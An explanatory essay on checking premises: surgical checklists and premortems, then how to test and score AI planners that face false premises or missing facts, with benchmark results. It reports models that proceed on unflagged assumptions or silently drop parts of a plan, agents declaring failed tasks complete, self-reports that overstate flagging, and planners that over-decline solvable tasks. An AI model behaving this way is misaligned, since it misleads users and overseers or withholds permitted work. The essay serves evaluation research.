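A surgical checklist has the team check its premises against the world, which a premortem can't do. Before the first incision, the team stops and confirms aloud details such as the patient's identity, the planned operation and the side of the body. If the paperwork lists the wrong knee, the patient or the mark on the leg can reveal the error.

According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, a 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and complications from 11 to 7 percent, after hospitals introduced the checklist. The study compared patients before and after the change, so its results would also include the effects of anything else that improved at the same time. Patient Safety Solutions notes a debate about whether the improvement came from the checklist itself or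 from a change in how the teams worked together.

Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists, which allowed a much larger test. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after adoption. The hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the first period alone. Patient Safety Solutions gives the adjusted results: complications went from 3.86 to 3.82 percent and deaths from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. Readmissions and emergency visits didn't improve either.

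A result that isn't significant can still be consistent with a real benefit. If the hospitals did about as many operations afterwards as before, a rough calculation puts the change in deaths between a very slight rise and a fall of about 18 percent. That rules out anything like the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009, at least in Ontario and within three months, but not a modest improvement, which might be all that anyone should expect. If errors the checklist covers cause 5 percent of deaths after surgery and the checklist prevents half of those deaths, the death rate would fall from 0.71 to 0.69 percent, a change too small for even this study to detect.

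Another explanation is that staff didn't carry out the checks they recorded. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers an editorial in which Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted hospitals' reports of near-perfect compliance. A nurse can tick a box without anyone looking at the patient. If that happened often, the Ontario result is weak evidence about careful checking, but still good evidence of what happens when a province tells hospitals to use a form.

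The wider evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2016) reviewed 25 studies. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one, and none of the significant falls was in a developed country. It is hard to say what caused the improvements, because only 4 of the 25 studies had a control group from the same period and hospitals often introduced the checklist alongside teamwork training. A checklist may help most where teams were not already making the checks. This would fit Ontario, where the starting death rate was less than half that in the 2009 study.

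### Noticing a problem and saying nothing

A person can notice a false premise and still let the plan go ahead. McDermott (2023), on a blog of the research organisation MITRE, describes a workshop on premortems that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, which turned out to be part of the lesson. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

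Klein says one reason so many projects fail is that people are reluctant to speak up during planning. In an ordinary meeting, the first person to object risks looking disloyal or ill-informed. In a premortem, the leader has already declared the plan a failure, so a good objection makes a participant look competent. This may account for more of the benefit than imagining the failure does, and it would explain why the developers with the shortcut had kept quiet until then. A study that counts only the reasons people write down in private would not measure this effect.

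Airlines try to decide when a crew should abandon a landing before the crew is under pressure. They typically set a height by which an approaching aircraft must be at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is *unstable*, and the crew should climb away and try again, a manoeuvre called a *go-around*. Missing any one of the conditions is enough, so the crew doesn't have to prove that the landing would end badly. The rule also relies on a fallback that pilots practise. But the crew must still make the decision close to the runway, when they may be running late, and the rule has no effect if they expect the landing to work out and carry on.

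Lower confidence and permission to object help in different situations. A pilot who already doubts the approach doesn't need a premortem, and one who sees nothing wrong won't use permission to object. A dispatcher who thinks the bridge may be closed but expects a reprimand for every late van may send the van anyway.

### People and machines compared

The experiments on people and models used different tasks and measures, so their scores don't show which is better. Students moved 16 to 28 percent of the missing probability to "other problems", while models on the Agent Planning Benchmark refused 33 percent of tasks with missing information. Readers can still compare how people and models fail and what helps them.

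People have a clear advantage over language models in getting outside knowledge. A driver can hear about a road closure on the radio without asking, and colleagues who have worked in different places can correct one another. A language model has only its training data and whatever its tools return, and consulting a second copy of it adds little. But the human advantage depends on people sharing what they know, and the people who played the operator in Ask2Decide often left out the one fact that would have corrected a wrong plan.

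People's experience limits how well they check premises and hold back. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Kates, who found that people on flood plains treat the largest recent flood as the largest they need to worry about. A learned world model has a similar limit when its rollouts drift back to situations that were common in training.

Neither people nor machines reliably become less sure when information is missing. Gehlbach and colleagues' participants were more confident when given only half the arguments, and the predictions of Khan and Šiljak's ensemble agreed more closely when the floor turned slippery. In both cases, the measure of doubt responded to disagreement among things already represented. Knowledge of the subject helps people, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much better than their predecessors at looking up a decisive fact. A program can also go through 500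 listed premises one by one, whereas a tired surgical team may rush through a list of twenty.

Permission to stop matters for language models too. Some Claude models rejected many more bad engineering problems when they were offered "flawed" as an answer, and Codex wrote far better alarms once their purpose was clear. These fixes are easier than changing the culture of an operating theatre. But stopping also has to be possible in practice. Waymo's cars, for example, waited in the road for an answer from overloaded staff.

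Accountability gives people a reason to check, because a surgeon or pilot may have to explain a decision to an inquiry and can lose a licence over it. It also gives them a reason to blame bad luck afterwards or to report checks that nobody made. A planner faces no such penalty, so the responsibility falls on the people who built it, set its thresholds and decided how many staff would answer its questions. Unlike the Ontario researchers, these people have a log of every check the program ran. They can use it to confirm that a check took place, but not that the check was capable of finding anything. The Seaquest check on rescued divers, for example, was not capable of finding anything.

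## Testing whether a planner notices what is wrong

An assessor can test whether a planner's checks catch a fault by introducing one into a task the planner already solves. If the planner can't solve the original task, its failure on the altered version may have nothing to do with the alteration.

### Four versions of one task

Suppose the van has a 30-minute deadline, which it can meet only if the bridge is open. The planner has the dispatcher's records and free access to a traffic camera at the bridge. The assessor prepares a complete version of the task and three others that each differ from it in one fact.

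| Version | What the planner gets | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Records list the bridge as open, and it is | Send the van over the bridge |
| False premise | Records list the bridge as open, but the camera shows a barrier | Report that no route meets the deadline |
| Needed fact removed | Records leave the bridge's status blank | Look at the camera, then plan |
| Irrelevant fact removed | Records leave out the color of the customer's door | Send the van over the bridge without asking |

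The second version needs the camera. Without it, the planner would get the same information as in the complete version, so no planner could tell the two apart.

A solver can confirm the right response to each version of a task. Given the true facts, it should find a plan for the complete version and prove that none exists for the version with the false premise. For a removed fact, the assessor solves the task for each value the fact could have. The fact is needed if the right response changes with the value, and irrelevant if the same plan is best every time. Refusing is right only if the planner also cannot recover the missing piece from its context or tools. Sun and colleagues set this condition for the unsolvable tasks in the Agent Planning Benchmark.

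Many tasks written in prose have no solver, so researchers run agents on them instead. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks and sorted the resulting variants by how agents performed on them. A variant is *outcome-critical* if every run fails, *divergent* if some runs succeed and the outcomes vary, and *benign* if every run reaches the same successful outcome. Some removals create a new task. Deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34", for example, leaves a complete request with a different answer. Of 233 variants of office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks.

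Unlike a solver's proof, these labels depend on which agents took part in the trials. In a set of 100 code-repair variants, 31 were labeled outcome-critical, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 of the 100 without being able to ask anyone, so it must have solved at least 10 of the 31.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, added a second check. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks. They kept a task only if models succeeded at most 5 percent of the time without help and at least one model succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time when all the gaps were filled. The second condition rules out tasks that are too hard even with complete information.

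How the assessor removes a fact also matters. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for agents than deleting it, because the phrase often led them to a confident wrong guess. Gaps are easier to miss when the next step looks obvious. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the entire task description with "xxxx" partway through a task and told the models they could ask for clarification. In simulated household tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 99.7 percent of responses when the situation suggested a next step, and in 28.9 percent when it still had a choice to make. A good test therefore includes gaps at points where an agent could easily continue out of routine.

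### What to score

An assessor needs at least four measures:

- the detection rate, which is the share of false premises the planner reports
- the false-abstention rate, which is the share of solvable tasks it declines
- the usefulness of its questions
- the quality of its first plan, before any feedback

The first two should be reported together, because a planner that declines everything has a perfect detection rate. Under a stricter score, a planner gets credit only if it handles all four versions of a task correctly. This rules out both a planner that always acts, which fails two versions, and one that always declines, which fails at least three.

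For questions, Trinh and colleagues use a score called Ask-F1. *Precision* is the share of questions that target a real gap, *recall* is the share of gaps that the questions resolve, and

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80 percent but its precision is only 8 percent, so its score is 14.5 percent.

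The first plan needs its own score because feedback can hide a failure to notice, as the operator's rejections did in Ask2Decide.

Task success alone can't show whether a planner noticed missing information or guessed correctly. Suppose the records don't show which of two addresses a customer lives at. An agent that picks one at random succeeds half the time, and so does an agent that always asks but then fails half its deliveries. The success rate doesn't show whether an agent needs to learn to ask or to deliver.

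Separate scores for precision and recall can also explain why a success rate is low. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 succeeded 86 percent of the time with full information and 17 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 91 to 39 percent. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026. They had the same precision, 54 percent, but GPT-5.4's recall, the share of gaps its questions resolved, was 23 percent and Opus's was 61 percent. When Opus could read the request but not explore the database, its recall fell to 11 percent. Many gaps become visible only after work begins, so asking a planner at the start whether anything is missing is a poor test.

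### Keeping the changes unseen

If developers know that a test removes tools, they can train the planner to compare the task with its list of tools. That check is useful, but it won't detect a false address. The assessor should therefore keep some kinds of change private, as well as some tasks. Trinh and colleagues keep 100 of their 300 tasks private.

Public tasks create another problem, because a model may remember the answer and not need the missing tool. New tasks would avoid this. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it happened in their test of missing tools, which they built from public datasets. They report that models correctly completed between 223 (GPT-5.5) and 678 (Qwen3.5-9B) supposedly impossible tasks. But each count equals the number of tasks on which that model failed to stop, so the counts don't establish how many answers were correct.

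### Five ways to respond to a gap

A planner that notices missing information still has to decide how to respond. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible responses into five categories. A judge finds the first missing fact that could change the result and labels the agent's first response to it. The categories aren't ranked, because the right response depends on how much harm a wrong assumption would do and how long it would take to get an answer.

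| Response | Example when the bridge's status is missing | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Holds the van until someone answers | A wrong guess would cost much more than the wait |
| Proceeds and asks | Proposes the bridge and asks whether it is open | The user can correct the plan before it takes effect |
| Proceeds with a flagged assumption | Sends the van with a note that the plan assumes an open bridge | Nobody can answer in time and the assumption is probably true |
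| Proceeds with an unflagged assumption | Treats the bridge as known to be open | Almost never, since a flag costs one sentence |
| Omits the part | Plans the other deliveries and doesn't mention this one | Almost never, since the user may not notice |

An agent that can look up the fact should usually do that first. The list also has no separate category for leaving out part of the plan and explaining why, which is often the best response when nobody can answer and a guess would be dangerous.

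Song and colleagues ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models often filled gaps without asking or telling the user. If a travel plan assumes a car without saying so, a user who relies on public transport might book accommodation before finding out.

Models' descriptions of their own behavior are a poor substitute for observing it. When 14 of the models answered a questionnaire about how they typically respond to missing information, 62.1 percent of their answers were "proceeds with flagged assumptions". In the tasks, the same models did this 35.5 percent of the time on average.

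Instructions changed some behaviors much more than others. Telling the model Gemma 4 31B to ask questions both before and after its first answer raised the share of runs in which it did so from 6 to 53 percent. Telling it to leave out whatever depended on missing information raised the share in which it did that only from 2 to 12 percent. Leaving those parts out is unhelpful, so the model's low compliance with the second instruction may be a good sign.

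### When false premises are rare

Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks have a false premise. A detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 16 of its 65 alarms, or 25 percent, are right. In general, if a share π of tasks have a false premise, the detector catches a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others,

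share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If half the tasks in a test had a false premise, 94 percent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Reporting only that figure would mislead anyone who uses the detector where false premises are rare. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the detector is right about 947 of the 1,000 tasks, while a program that never raises an alarm is right about 980.

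A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if responding to an alarm takes little effort. Suppose every false premise is a belief that a closed bridge is open. Before the detector runs, the chance of a closure is 2 percent, and knowing about a closure saves 45 minutes, so a 2-minute call before every trip would take more time than it saves. The call is worth making after an alarm, when the chance rises to 25 percent, but not when there is no alarm and the chance is 0.4 percent.

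The next table compares three settings of the alarm threshold over the 1,000 trips. The middle row is the detector described above, and the other two are made up for comparison. The last two columns give the minutes saved, compared with always taking the bridge, if the dispatcher responds to every alarm by making a call or by sending the van on the ring road.

| Threshold | Closures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Saved by calling | Saved by switching route |
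|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 10 | 55% | 496 | 390 |
| Middle | 16 | 49 | 25% | 590 | −15 |
| Loose | 19 | 196 | 9% | 425 | −2,085 |

The middle threshold is best if an alarm leads to a call, and the strict one is best if it leads directly to a detour. If an alarm led to a refusal to deliver, the threshold would usually need to be even stricter, because each false alarm would leave a customer without a parcel. A developer therefore has to decide what an alarm will trigger before choosing the threshold.

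The calculation also requires an estimate of how common false premises are in real tasks, which the test can't provide because the assessor decided how many to plant. Checking a random sample of real tasks would provide this estimate. The sample has to include tasks that raised no alarm, because those contain the faults the planner missed.

### Judges that accept too much

Assessors often use a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded, and these judges tend to be lenient. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,019 recorded computer tasks that people had labelled as successes or failures. The judges often accepted failed runs in which the agent declared the task complete. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70 percent of the time and the average judge 52 percent, which is close to chance. A planner that has overlooked a false premise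 will usually report success, so this bias favors the planners that the test is meant to catch.

The examples in a judge's prompt can make it more lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge shown mostly examples of accepted answers approved 86.0 percent of answers in one dataset, 29.5 percentage points more than people did. When most of the examples were rejections, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate.

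An assessor can partly correct for known errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of success. In the simplest correction of this kind,

true success rate = (share accepted − f) / (d − f)

where d is the share of real successes the judge accepts and f is the share of failures it accepts. If d is 95 percent, f is 20 percent and the judge accepts 65 percent of runs, the true success rate is 60 percent. Estimating d and f requires some runs that people have labelled. Where possible, it is better to check the final state of the environment and not use a judge at all.

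Human labels aren't perfect either. When three people applied AgentHabit's categories to the same runs, they all agreed on only 47 percent of the labels.

### Simulated users who say too much

If a simulated user mentions the missing fact before the agent asks, the test no longer measures whether the agent would have noticed that it was missing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the user in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users tended to give complete information at the start and were too cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison and found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated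 users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

Simulated users can also be less helpful than real people, as in Ask2Decide, where a simulated operator gave agents less help with their first plans than people did. AgentHabit addresses this bias by sorting each user's facts in advance into those the simulated user may volunteer, those it gives only when asked or when a further condition is met, and those it never reveals. It also leaves some decisions to the agent. These rules control what the agent can learn, but only a comparison with real people can confirm that the conversations are realistic.

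### Prompts that hint at a trap

Cheng and colleagues told every model to check feasibility first, so their results measure how well models detect missing tools when told to look for them. Models would probably detect fewer without that instruction. Even giving a model a button for asking questions is a hint that something may be missing.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a planner asks for missing information. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same incomplete tasks with different notes about the user. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the note said the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when the note said the user was busy and should not be disturbed. An assessor should test the planner with the prompt it will have in actual use, test it again with a hint added, and report both results. If detection rises sharply with the hint, the planner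 can detect the problems but doesn't do so unprompted.

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so an agent could learn that there is always something to ask. Mixing in tasks without gaps removes that clue and shows how often the agent asks unnecessary questions.

### Too few unsolvable tasks

Unsolvable tasks take a lot of work to write and verify, so tests often contain few of them. If a planner detects 8 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate is 49 to 94 percent. For 80 out of 100, the interval is 71 to 87 percent.

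Many variants of the same task provide less information than an equal number of independent tasks. Pu and colleagues' 85 office variants come from only 13 tasks. If results for variants of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 85 provide about as much information as 23 independent tasks. Reporting results by original task as well as by variant would show whether one or two tasks account for most of the detections.

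The number of solvable tasks matters just as much when false premises are rare. A planner that raises no false alarms on 50 solvable tasks could have a false-alarm rate of almost 6 percent, or about 57 false alarms in the 1,000 trips above. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.5 percent, an assessor would need about 600 solvable tasks with no false alarms.
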